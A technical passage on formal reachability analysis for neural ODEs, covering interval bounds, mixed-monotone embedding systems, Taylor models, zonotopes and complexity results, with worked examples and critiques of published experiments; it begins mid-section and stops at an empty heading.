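A method can avoid much of this loss by keeping linear relations between variables. Because activations are nonlinear, the method has to relax each one, replacing it with a linear function and an error band. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the narrowest band with parallel sides lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Its height is 0.5, so even for a known x, the band only restricts the unit's output to an interval of length 0.5. On an interval of width w centred at zero, the height is w/4. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the height shrinks faster as w decreases, in proportion to w². If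 x cannot change sign, ReLU is linear on the whole range and the relaxation adds no error.

In a neural ODE, this error is in the velocity, and it accumulates like the ε term in Grönwall's bound. Shorter time steps do not remove it, because it depends on the width of the set rather than the length of the step.

### What splitting costs

Smaller sets reduce both of these errors. If we cut [0, 1] into k equal pieces, interval arithmetic puts x − x within ±1/k on each piece. A verifier can split the initial set in the same way, but in n dimensions, k pieces per side make kⁿ boxes. Halving every side gives 1,024 boxes in ten dimensions and about 10²³⁶ for a 28-by-28 image, where each pixel is a dimension.

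k must also be large if the method inflates each piece. Suppose an integrator takes very small steps on the rotating square, and we want the final enclosure to be at most twice as wide as the true set. Each piece still grows by a factor of about 535, so we need roughly 534 pieces per side, or about 285,000 boxes in only two dimensions.

Zhang and Yap bound the number of pieces for a method that does control its own errors. To cover the reachable set at time T to an accuracy of ε, the number is of order

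(2w e^(μT)/ε)ⁿ,

where w is the largest width of the initial box. The exponent contains μ, the largest logarithmic norm in the region that the trajectories visit. This is a number computed from the Jacobian that bounds how fast nearby trajectories separate. If they do separate, the cost can grow exponentially with the time horizon as well as with the dimension. In an experiment on the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables, Zhang and Yap's program used 8 initial boxes for a horizon of 1, 10 for a horizon of 2 and 56 for a horizon of 4.

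Following only the boundary of an n-dimensional initial box reduces the number of pieces only if each axis is divided into more than 2n parts. With k parts per axis, the 2n faces give 2n·k^(n−1) pieces, compared with kⁿ for the whole box. Sampling trajectories avoids the subdivision but gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Linear fields, and why ReLU fields are different

For a linear neural ODE, nothing needs splitting. If g(z) = Az for a fixed matrix A, the solution is

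z(T) = e^(AT) z(0), where e^(AT) = I + AT + (AT)²/2! + (AT)³/3! + …

The same matrix e^(AT) maps every initial state to its state at time T. A linear map sends a polytope to a polytope whose corners are among the images of the original corners, so mapping the corners is enough to find the reachable set at time T. For the rotating field at T = π/4, this gives the tilted square itself rather than the box around it. A constant term in the field only shifts the result.

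The only remaining error is numerical, because a computer must truncate the series and round. In this example, stopping after the tenth power leaves an error in the matrix of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a sound tool can widen the result to cover this error. But the result is exact only at the chosen time. Over a time interval, the rotating square sweeps out a region with a curved outline, which polytopes can't match exactly, so a flowpipe made of polytopes has to overestimate the reachable set, even for a linear system.

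*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2020) states that exact solutions are limited to linear equations and that nonlinear ones require an over-approximation. This is true for a typical network, but a few nonlinear equations, such as dx/dt = x(1 − x), have closed-form solutions.

ReLU fields look like an exception, because they are made of linear pieces and the exponential formula (with a shift) holds on each piece. The trouble is that trajectories from the same initial set move from one piece to the next at different times. Take the field

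dz₁/dt = 1, dz₂/dt = ReLU(z₁),

and start from the line segment where z₂ = 0 and z₁ lies between −1 and 0. The trajectory from (a, 0) gets to z₁ = 0 at time −a, and z₂ rises only after that. At time 1 the state is (1 + a, (1 + a)²/2), so the straight segment has become an arc of a parabola.

No convex set can enclose an arc tightly. Zhang and Yap consider a similar case, where the reachable set is the curve y = x² for x between −1 and 1. Every convex enclosure of that curve contains the point (0, 1), which differs from every reachable state by at least 0.618 in some coordinate. This error would remain even with a perfect integrator. A union of small boxes can follow the curve, but Zhang and Yap's program needed 213 boxes for an accuracy of 0.3 and 46,421 for an accuracy of 0.02.

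General-purpose flowpipe methods for nonlinear fields are therefore sound but incomplete. Zhang and Yap prove that one algorithm always halts with a cover within ε of the reachable set, provided that every solution exists up to time T. They call it complete only in this sense. Running it with smaller and smaller ε would eventually prove any safety property that holds with some margin, but would never settle a case where the reachable set comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it. The algorithm also needs a field with many derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The current program uses ordinary machine arithmetic, so its covers are not yet rigorous.

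### How hard is the general problem?

An algorithm that always halts may still take far too long. In *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, Kawamura (2010) studies how long it takes to compute the solution to n binary digits in a very small case, with one state variable, one starting point, and time running from 0 to 1. The field is Lipschitz, and a program can compute its value to n digits in time polynomial in n.

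Euler's method can compute the solution with polynomial memory because each state can overwrite the last, though it may need exponentially many steps. Kawamura proves that for some of these fields the solution is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time method for computing its digits could therefore be used to solve, in polynomial time, every problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible.

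The proof encodes a computer's memory in the digits of the state. The Lipschitz condition requires nearby states to have nearly equal velocities, so each digit can influence only much lower digits at the next moment. Kawamura shows that a computation under this restriction is still PSPACE-complete.

Unless P = PSPACE, the theorem rules out a fast method that relies only on Lipschitz continuity, but it does not show that any particular neural ODE is hard to solve. The field in the proof reserves a separate stretch of time for each possible input string, so it packs infinitely many stretches into the interval from 0 to 1, which no finite ReLU or tanh network can do. The theorem also describes how computing time grows with the number of binary digits of accuracy, and an accuracy of 0.001 takes only about ten.

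Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) come closer to actual neural networks in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They repeatedly apply one fixed ReLU network, with four units per layer, to a state with four coordinates. The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and stores the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of the coordinates. The fourth coordinate flags any starting state that turns out not to encode a valid tape, so the initial set can be an ordinary box.

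The problem is to decide whether some state in the initial box reaches a target box within K steps. Its difficulty depends on how the input specifies K:

- If the input spells K out with one symbol per step, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes polynomial time, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.
- If the input gives K in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. Twenty digits can then stand for a million steps, and even the check may take exponential time.
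- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every case correctly.

Even approximating the smallest output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases.

Bournez and colleagues then transfer these results to neural ODEs of dimension 5. They add a coordinate so that leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero, can imitate ReLU. They treat each layer as one step of Lie–Trotter splitting, a solver that follows two parts of the field in turn instead of together. The field is piecewise affine in the state and changes at whole-number times. The result applies to this solver map with a very coarse step size of 1. They note that the exact flow generally gives different values, and they leave open whether the exact flow of a Lipschitz piecewise-affine field can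 simulate a Turing machine at all.

The proof of the transfer also seems to have a gap. It requires every layer to have an invertible matrix, so the whole network must send different inputs to different outputs. But the simulating network updates its flag to the larger of the old flag and the new error, so two different old flags can give the same new one.

A simpler construction avoids the problem for solver maps. If N is the simulating network and the vector field is g(z) = N(z) − z, then one Euler step of size 1 gives z + g(z) = N(z), exactly the network's output. The field is a ReLU network that does not depend on time, and the dimension is 4 instead of 5. All three hardness results therefore hold for neural ODEs with this Euler solver, but they still imply nothing about the exact flow.

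Bournez and colleagues also use their theorem to explain a practical observation, that complete verifiers slow down rapidly as the integration time grows. The two works they cite, Katz and colleagues (2017) and Wang and colleagues (2021), do not support this observation because they present verifiers for ordinary feedforward networks, which have no integration time. In their main text, Bournez and colleagues cite the same works for a different observation, that depth dominates the cost, and concede that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. A slowdown is plausible, since unrolling a fixed-step solver turns a longer integration time into greater depth. But lost dependence and repeated splitting could cause it even if the network does not encode a Turing machine.

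The simulation depends on actual expansion, since every shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier than NEXP-complete or undecidable if the network never moves two states further apart, but they have not proved it.

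## What can interval bounds achieve?

An axis-aligned box takes the least memory to store of any shape, but it also accumulates the most error from wrapping. Mixed monotonicity turns interval bounds on the velocity into a differential equation for two opposite corners of a moving box, the lower corner l and the upper corner u. For a vector field with n coordinates, this gives a system of 2n ordinary differential equations, called the embedding system. A single solution of this system gives a box at every time.

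### Building the corner equations

The entry J_ij of the Jacobian is the rate at which velocity i changes as coordinate j increases. To bound how slowly x_i can rise on the lower face x_i = l_i, we need the smallest value of velocity i on that face. This occurs with x_j at its lower bound if J_ij is never negative in the region that the trajectories visit, and at its upper bound if J_ij is never positive there. The diagonal entry J_ii does not matter because x_i is fixed on the face.

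The sign of J_ij may also vary, with J_ij anywhere between −a and b. The method can then set x_j to its lower bound and subtract a·w_j from the resulting velocity, where w_j = u_j − l_j is the box's width. This is safe because adding a·x_j to the velocity makes it non-decreasing in x_j. Using the upper bound and subtracting b·w_j is also safe, so the method can use whichever of a and b is smaller.

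The result is a decomposition function d(x, y), which takes two states. Sayed and colleagues give three conditions:

- d(x, x) = g(x), so the original field is recovered when the two states agree;
- d_i never decreases when x_j increases, for any j other than i;
- d_i never increases when any coordinate of y increases.

The embedding system is then

dl/dt = d(l, u), du/dt = d(u, l).

One solution is enough for every trajectory that starts in the box. To leave through the lower face in coordinate i, a trajectory x would first have to reach x_i = l_i with its other coordinates still inside. At that moment

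dx_i/dt = d_i(x, x) ≥ d_i(l, u) = dl_i/dt,

because replacing the other coordinates of the first x by those of l can only lower d_i, and so can replacing the second x by u. The trajectory therefore rises at least as fast as the face does. (If the two speeds are equal, one lowers the face's speed by a small ε, repeats the argument with a strict inequality, and lets ε go to zero.) The upper faces work the same way.

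### Two neurons

Take the field

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(x₂), dx₂/dt = −x₂ − tanh(x₁).

J₁₂ is positive and J₂₁ is negative everywhere, so the corner equations are

dl₁/dt = −l₁ + tanh(l₂), dl₂/dt = −l₂ − tanh(u₁),
du₁/dt = −u₁ + tanh(u₂), du₂/dt = −u₂ − tanh(l₁).

Start from the square with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. RK4 with a step of 0.25 gives the following at time 1:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
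|---|---|---|
| Corner equations | 0.138 to 0.313 | −0.365 to −0.201 |
| Sampled trajectories | 0.167 to 0.282 | −0.331 to −0.237 |

The box is 1.5 times as wide as necessary in x₁ and 1.7 times in x₂. Sampling the four corners of the square is enough to find the necessary widths here, because up to time π/2 each final coordinate is monotone in each starting coordinate and so reaches its extremes at corners.

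The overestimation has a simple source. When all the off-diagonal signs are fixed, the widths obey

dw_i/dt = J_ii w_i + Σ |J_ij| w_j (summing over j ≠ i),

with each Jacobian entry averaged along a line across the box. The absolute values discard the difference between a field that turns a set and one that stretches it. Near the origin, the two-neuron field turns states while pulling them inwards, and their distance from the origin halves about every 0.7 time units. The width equations there have −1 on the diagonal and +1 off it, so a box with equal sides hardly shrinks at all. Starting from [−0.1, 0.1] in both coordinates, it takes about 450 time units to halve.

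### The corner equations also need a sound solver

The comparison argument applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, which RK4 only approximates. Numerical error can make the computed enclosure miss reachable states. For dx/dt = −5x on [−0.1, 0.1], the corner equations are dl/dt = −5l and du/dt = −5u. A single Euler step of 0.2 multiplies both corners by zero, so the computed enclosure is the point 0, while the reachable set is about [−0.037, 0.037].

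Sayed and colleagues call TNODEV sound, but it solves the embedding system once with a numerical ODE solver. With a small tolerance, the solver's error is probably far smaller than the slack in the box, though this doesn't prove that the box contains every reachable state. A validated integrator would provide that proof, and it would be easy to apply here because the embedding system starts from a single point rather than a set.

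Another option is to check the curves after computing them. LeanDojo's *Verify*, a software module for ODE enclosures, takes candidate lower and upper curves for an equation du/dt = f(t, u). It checks over small time boxes that the lower curve never rises faster than f allows and the upper curve never rises more slowly. If these inequalities hold, it does not matter how the curves were found. In several dimensions, the checks are dl/dt ≤ d(l, u) and du/dt ≥ d(u, l) for each coordinate.

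For a model that uses Euler's method, solving the corner equations with the same method and step size h can bound the model's outputs directly. If h is small enough that 1 + h J_ii never becomes negative, each Euler step keeps the states between the corners. In real arithmetic, the computed box then encloses every output of the model's Euler solver.

### What the experiments measured

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel applied this to neural ODEs using TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability. Besides the continuous-time method, they tested a sampled-data method, which bounds the flow map φ_T directly instead of using the vector field. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) explains the underlying rule for an ordinary function. The rule bounds each output by evaluating the function at two opposite corners of the input box and adding an error term wherever a derivative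 can take both signs. For a flow, those derivatives are the sensitivities of the final state to the initial state. In the two-neuron example, their signs are fixed for T up to π/2, so the sampled-data method could return the smallest possible box if it could prove those signs.

Each method has three variants. The single-step variant goes straight from time 0 to T. The incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the box it has reached. The boundary variant starts from the faces of the initial box instead of the whole box. Sayed and colleagues compared them with CORA and NNV 2.0 on a two-dimensional spiral (T = 1) and a five-dimensional fixed-point attractor (T = 2), both with tanh activations. Their slides do not define a unit for the sizes, but smaller sizes mean tighter bounds.

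| Method | Spiral, seconds | Spiral, size | Attractor, seconds | Attractor, size in x₁–x₂ | Attractor, size in x₃–x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| NNV 2.0, full set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 | 8.74 |
| Continuous-time, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| Continuous-time, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
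| Continuous-time, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| Sampled-data, single-step | 0.95 | 12.14 | 1.34 | 33.57 | 40.67 |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 111.16 | 23.24 | 48.06 | 18.92 | 43.64 |
| Sampled-data, boundary | 4.35 | 12.14 | 12.76 | 33.57 | 40.67 |

On the attractor, the continuous-time boxes are tighter than NNV's sets and about twice the size of CORA's. On the spiral, where the set turns, they are about 15 times the size of CORA's.

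The interval method is faster, but some of the headline figures overstate its advantage. The slides list the single-step method as 25 times faster than CORA and 6 times faster than NNV on the spiral, and 131 times faster than CORA on the attractor. These ratios appear to mix variants. The 25 matches CORA's boundary runtime divided by the interval method's boundary runtime, the 6 matches NNV's runtime divided by the same number, and the 131 matches CORA's boundary runtime divided by the single-step runtime. Comparing full-set runs with the single-step method gives factors of 30 and 26 on the spiral, and 16 and 14 on the attractor.

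These timings may not include all the computation the method needs. To bound the Jacobian, it needs a region that contains every trajectory up to time T, which is itself a reach tube. TNODEV gets this tube from CORA, but Sayed and colleagues leave that step out when they list the computation required for one reachability call. In their newer comparison on the spiral, CORA takes 24.99 seconds and the interval method takes 0.30, so the 0.30 can hardly include a CORA run of the same quality. A much coarser tube might be enough. Some networks, such as those with tanh activations, don't need a tube, because the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, which bounds the Jacobian everywhere, though often loosely.

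The incremental variant gave no improvement in continuous time, although it took 96 times as much computation on the spiral. This is expected if the Jacobian bounds stay the same, because restarting a differential equation from its current state continues the same solution. Restarting can help only if the method computes tighter Jacobian bounds for each shorter interval and those bounds change the decomposition. The sampled-data method wraps the set in a new box at each restart, and on the spiral the size nearly doubled, almost reaching the continuous-time value.

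### Starting from the faces

Each face of the initial box has zero width in one coordinate, so its corner equations start from a narrower set. For the two-neuron field with both coordinates starting in [−0.1, 0.1], running the corner equations on the full box gives bounds of about ±0.100 at time 1. Running them on each of the four edges separately and taking the smallest box that contains all four results gives ±0.088. The true range is ±0.051.

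Dropping the interior is sound for an exact flow because the flow is a homeomorphism, but not for a general network. The function 1 − x² maps both ends of [−1, 1] to 0 and the midpoint to 1, so following only the ends would miss almost the whole range. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* therefore applies the idea to invertible networks, and Sayed and colleagues describe how it combines boundary analysis with CORA's zonotopes. In the table, CORA's boundary runs are tighter than its full-set runs but take 4 to 8 times as long.

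If no face needs splitting, there is one run for each of the 2n faces, so the number of runs grows linearly with the dimension n. The benefit tends to fall as n grows, because each face fixes only one coordinate and keeps full width in the other n − 1. For a 28-by-28 image, there would be 1,568 runs, each with 783 uncertain pixels.

For some fields, the boundary variant gains nothing even in low dimensions. It halved the continuous-time size on the spiral but changed no figure on the attractor. The attractor's field is τx + W tanh(x) with τ = −10⁻⁶, and the first two columns of W are zero, so x₁ and x₂ affect only themselves. Fixing x₁ on a face therefore leaves the bounds on the other four coordinates as wide as before, and fixing x₂ leaves those on x₁ as wide as before, so together these faces reproduce the full box.

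### Better decompositions and smaller boxes

A vector field has many decomposition functions, and some give much tighter bounds than others. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], whose exact range is [0, 1]. Writing f as x minus 2·max(x − 1, 0), a difference of two non-decreasing functions, gives the bounds [−2, 2]. Writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. The paper proves that no difference of two non-decreasing functions can give an interval narrower than the function's total variation, which here is 2 (a rise of 1 and a fall of 1).

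Fingerhut and colleagues build networks that are such differences by construction, and they add a penalty on the width of the output box during training. On a model of connected tanks, the boxes were 1.88 times the sampled range without the penalty. A small penalty reduced this to 1.00 with almost no loss of accuracy, while the heaviest penalty lowered R², a measure of fit, from nearly 1 to 0.86. A neural ODE with a field of this form would have a decomposition valid everywhere and so need no preliminary tube, but they tested only feed-forward networks, some of them applied repeatedly in discrete time.

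If a trained field lacks this structure, a network verifier can supply the bounds. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines a decomposition of a system's dynamics with a verifier's bounds on its neural controller. The verifier can be CROWN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions over the current box. The JAX toolbox immrax makes interval bounds and embedding trajectories differentiable. Gradient descent can then adjust weights to shrink a later box or to train a polytope that trajectories never leave.

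Splitting the initial box also helps if it is done in the right places, which can be found from the width equations. The largest width grows at a rate of at most the largest value of J_ii + Σ |J_ij|, which is the logarithmic norm for distance measured by the largest coordinate. Where this is negative, boxes shrink without splitting, so splits are more useful elsewhere. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses an estimate of the contraction rate to decide when and where to split.

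TNODEV uses a simpler rule. It multiplies each side's half-width by the largest Jacobian entry in that coordinate's column, then halves the side with the highest product. On a 12-dimensional cart-and-pole system, Sayed and colleagues needed 32 pieces with this rule and 1,019 when they always halved the widest side. The initial box was only ±0.0001 in each coordinate.

This method cannot yet handle high-dimensional, densely coupled fields, because the sum of |J_ij| has hundreds of terms and splitting one side of the box barely changes it. Sayed and colleagues tried the embedding system on digit classifiers whose ODE layers have 676 and 1,690 coordinates. It verified no images on either network within their time and splitting limits when every pixel was uncertain. It did verify some individual images when only one pixel was uncertain, taking about 26 minutes for each. Both ODE layers are linear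 and the matrix exponential gives their flow exactly, so the failure comes from enclosing the set in a box at every instant.

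## How do Taylor models and zonotopes build a flowpipe?

A box stores the range of each coordinate but not which initial state led to which current state. Taylor models and zonotopes keep some of this information by describing the current state as a function of the initial state. This takes more computation per step but gives a much tighter flowpipe when the vector field rotates the set.

### One Taylor-model step

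A Taylor model is a polynomial q plus an interval I that bounds the polynomial's error. In a flowpipe, q depends on the time t since the start of the step and on normalized variables a, one per state coordinate, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The model is valid if, for every a and every t in the step, the exact solution minus q(a, t) lies in I.

As an example, the field dx/dt = −tanh(x) is a neural ODE with a single tanh unit, and x starts anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. In normalized form, the initial set is x(0) = 0.5 + 0.1a. The step length is h = 0.1.

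The polynomial comes from Picard iteration. The Picard operator P turns any candidate path y into another path,

(Py)(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ g(y(s)) ds.

The exact solution is the only path that the Picard operator P leaves unchanged, and applying P repeatedly to a rough guess brings the guess closer to the solution. Truncated Picard iteration drops the high-degree terms after each application.

Start from the constant path 0.5 + 0.1a. To lowest order, its velocity is −tanh(0.5) = −0.4621, so the first iteration gives 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.4621t. For the second, use tanh(0.5 + u) ≈ 0.4621 + 0.7864u with u = 0.1a − 0.4621t, and integrate:

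q(a, t) = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.4621t − 0.0786at + 0.1817t².

This includes every term up to total degree 2 in a and t. (The coefficients here are rounded. A tool would put their rounding errors in the remainder.)

Next, guess a remainder interval, say I = [−0.002, 0.002], and apply P to every path of the form q + e, where e(s) stays in I. The result differs from q by

0.0309at² − 0.0476t³ − 0.7864 ∫e ds + ∫ρ ds,

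where ρ is the error of the linear approximation to −tanh. By Taylor's theorem ρ lies between 0 and 0.385u², because tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)) never exceeds 0.385. Here u = q + e − 0.5 is at most 0.139 in size, so ρ is at most 0.0075. The table gives the range of each term over the whole step.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| 0.0309at² | −0.00031 to 0.00031 |
| −0.0476t³ | −0.00005 to 0 |
| −0.7864 ∫e ds | −0.00016 to 0.00016 |
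| ∫ρ ds | 0 to 0.00075 |
| Sum | −0.00052 to 0.00122 |

The sum lies inside the guessed interval, so the check succeeds and the model is valid. Repeating the calculation with this smaller interval as the new guess tightens it to about [−0.00046, 0.00108]. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this loop, shrinking the remainder if the check succeeds and enlarging the guess and trying again if it fails.

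The check can fail even when the guess is correct. With I = [−0.0005, 0.0005], the upper end of the sum is still about 0.0011, so the check fails. The polynomial's true error does stay within I, but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

At t = 0.1 the model reads 0.4556 + 0.0921a plus the remainder, which covers [0.3630, 0.5489]. For this field we can compare it with the exact solution. The rate of change of sinh(x) is cosh(x) times −tanh(x), which is −sinh(x), so

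sinh x(t) = e^(−t) sinh x(0).

This sends 0.4 to 0.3636 and 0.6 to 0.5482. The enclosure is less than 1% wider than the true set. Interval arithmetic on a single Euler step, x − 0.1 tanh(x), gives [0.346, 0.562]. This interval is wider than the initial set, even though the true set has shrunk. The Taylor model avoids this widening by keeping the dependence on a.

Higher orders make the remainder much smaller. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives the first step that Ariadne, a tool based on Taylor models, computed for the van der Pol oscillator. The initial box is 0.3 by 0.1, the step is about 0.02 long, and the remainder of the local flow is below 10⁻⁸ in both coordinates.

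### Why the check proves containment

Schauder's fixed-point theorem is usually used to justify the check. The paths q + e form a convex set that P maps into itself, so P leaves some path in that set unchanged, and that path must be the solution. The check is therefore not circular, even though it both assumes and concludes that the path's error stays in I.

If the computed interval lies strictly inside I, an elementary argument also shows that the exact solution's error, x(t) − q(a, t), stays in I. For any fixed starting point, the error is initially zero, which is inside I. If it later left I, there would be a first time t₁ at which it reached an end of the interval. Up to t₁ the solution is one of the paths to which the check applies, so P maps it to a path whose error at t₁ is strictly inside I. But P leaves the solution unchanged, so the solution's error at t₁ cannot also be at an end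 of I.

Qian and Platzer use a formal version of this argument. They prove that differential dynamic logic, a proof system for statements about differential equations, can derive every enclosure that passes the Picard check with some margin.

Neither argument uses a derivative of the field, so the check remains sound for ReLU fields as long as the method has valid bounds on the network's output.

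### Passing the end set on

The end set must be in normalized form to serve as the initial set for the next step. In one dimension, this only requires shifting the centre by the remainder's midpoint and adding the remainder's half-width to the coefficient of a. The example then continues from about 0.4559 + 0.0930b, with a new variable b in [−1, 1].

In several dimensions, the remainder is a box, and the wrapping effect returns when the flow rotates the box. Tools limit this effect in two ways.

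Preconditioning splits the Taylor model into two parts. One describes the local flow in coordinates that suit the current set, for instance with axes that rotate with it. The other maps the original normalized variables to those coordinates. New remainders are boxes in these coordinates, so they fit the set better.

With symbolic remainders, the method stores each remainder with the linear map that has acted on it since, and boxes each one only at the end. Suppose the rotating field takes 64 steps per full turn and each step adds a new remainder of ±δ in both coordinates. After one turn, the total is about ±81δ, compared with about ±3,200δ if the method boxes the accumulated remainder after every step. The list of stored remainders grows with every step, so Shen and Chou keep only a short one.

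Each step must also start from a set that contains the entire end set of the previous step. The one-step proofs then combine into a proof for the full time horizon.

### The zonotope route

A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_m contains every point c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m with each β between −1 and 1. A linear map acts separately on the centre and each generator, and adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both operations are exact, so linear flows cause no wrapping.

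For a nonlinear field, conservative linearization reduces each step to this case. Choose a point z* near the middle of the set, let A be the Jacobian there, and write u = z − z*. Then

du/dt = g(z*) + Au + ℓ,

where ℓ is the linearization error. If ℓ stays in a known set over the step, the solution is

u(h) = e^(Ah) u(0) + ∫₀ʰ e^(A(h−s)) (g(z*) + ℓ(s)) ds.

The first term turns and stretches the zonotope exactly. The constant g(z*) shifts it, and the error set adds new generators.

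To bound ℓ, the method needs a region that contains every trajectory during the step, which it finds by guessing and checking. In the example, [0.34, 0.6] works because the velocity there lies between −0.54 and 0, so no trajectory from [0.4, 0.6] can leave within 0.1 time units. In fact, none falls below 0.346. With z* = 0.5, u is therefore at most 0.154 in size, and ℓ lies between 0 and 0.0092. The exponential is e^(−0.0786) = 0.9244, and the state at the end of the step is

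0.4556 + 0.0924a + [0, 0.0009].

This covers [0.3631, 0.5489], almost the same interval as the Taylor model gives.

To cover the times within the step, the method encloses the start and end sets in one zonotope and enlarges it to account for the curvature of the trajectories between them.

In n dimensions, each step can add n generators, so a five-dimensional system gains up to 500 in 100 steps. Tools therefore replace some generators, usually short ones, with a box that contains their sum. For example, the generator (0.01, 0.01) describes a diagonal line segment, but its box is a square with generators (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). This replacement brings back some wrapping, but only for the part of the set that the box replaces.

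The linearization error grows with the square of the set's width, so this method works best on narrow initial sets.

### What polynomial zonotopes add

A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, so it cannot follow a set that bends. A polynomial zonotope can, because it allows products and powers of the parameters. Its points have the form

c + Σᵢ (α₁^(e₁ᵢ) α₂^(e₂ᵢ) ⋯) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ,

with whole-number exponents and every α and β in [−1, 1]. The last sum is an ordinary zonotope, which can hold remainders.

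The curve y = x² for x between −1 and 1, which no convex set encloses tightly, is a polynomial zonotope with one parameter, written (α, α²). A Taylor model at a fixed time is also a polynomial zonotope, with the polynomial as the dependent part and the remainder as a box. The two approaches differ mainly in how they advance the set. CORA's polynomial-zonotope method can keep the vector field's quadratic terms and bound only the rest, instead of linearizing the field.

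A polynomial zonotope is harder to check against an unsafe set than an ordinary zonotope. Over an ordinary zonotope, the largest value of a coordinate is the centre's value plus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries for that coordinate. For a polynomial zonotope, the method has to bound a polynomial over a box, and a quick interval bound may lose the extra precision that the polynomial terms provide.

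Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, each with fixed and adaptive settings, on a neural ODE that models a damped oscillator. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the differences were visible only after zooming in. With two augmented dimensions, only the fixed-step zonotope method finished within the two-hour limit, and they used it for all their later nonlinear neural ODEs.

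### Putting a network into the field

The example needs a Taylor expansion of only one tanh. For a whole network, the tool works layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the state's polynomials, which is also a polynomial. The tool bounds its range, expands tanh or sigmoid about the middle of that range, and substitutes the polynomial into the expansion. It then moves terms whose degree is too high into the remainder and passes the result to the next layer. Picard iteration repeats this pass through the network several times per step.

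The zonotope method uses the network's derivatives instead. The Jacobian at z* is a product of the weight matrices and the activation slopes, and interval bounds on the second derivatives limit ℓ. NNVODE accepts a field written with matrix multiplications, but Flow*, a tool based on Taylor models, requires a separate formula for the derivative of each state coordinate, so the user has to convert the network first.

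Taylor models quickly become computationally demanding. A polynomial of degree 4 in the state coordinates and time has 35 possible terms for two coordinates, 2,380 for twelve, and 1,353,275 for 72, and every unit in the network needs its own polynomial. The degree also grows with each layer, so three layers of cubic approximations would give degree 27 without truncation. Remainders add up when a unit has many inputs. If a unit receives 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1 and each input has a remainder of ±r, the weighted sum has a remainder of ±10r, because interval arithmetic does not let the errors cancel.

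ReLU causes a different problem, because a Taylor expansion of any order cannot reproduce its kink when the input's range contains zero. For example, expanding ReLU at 0.1 gives the polynomial x, whose error at −0.9 is 0.9. Fitting a polynomial to the whole range reduces the error. On [−1, 1], x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of ReLU, whereas the best line is off by up to 1/4. But the error of the best polynomial of degree N falls only in proportion to 1/N, so high degrees help little. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assume continuously differentiable activations such as tanh and sigmoid in their nonlinear ODE layers.

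A Taylor expansion of a smooth activation can also fail if the input range is wide. In the complex plane, tanh becomes infinite at ±iπ/2, and sigmoid at ±iπ. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its expansion point to the nearest such pole, which is about 1.57 for tanh expanded at 0. If a unit has a weight of 20, its input exceeds that distance when the state varies by ±0.08.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* replaces the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which matches the activation at points spread over the whole range. The Chebyshev error decreases geometrically with the degree on a range of any width, although wider ranges need higher degrees. For sigmoid on [−4, 4], the largest error at degree 8 is 2.1 for Taylor and 0.0018 for Chebyshev, and the Taylor error grows to about 1.6 million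 at degree 64.

The gain from Chebyshev polynomials is much smaller once a system contains more than one activation. On random tanh layers with 16 units, the Taylor enclosures were 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev ones when the inputs varied by ±0.5, and 45.7 times as wide when they varied by ±6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. In feedback loops at degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did when the field was not a polynomial. They gave no gain for a ReLU controller and did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

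A modest improvement can still determine whether a proof succeeds. On a damped oscillator and a system with a sigmoid gate, the Taylor enclosure blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev version completed both runs and proved the specification. Neither system was a neural ODE, and the proofs cover repeated application of an RK4 step, not the exact flow.

### Taylor models on a GPU

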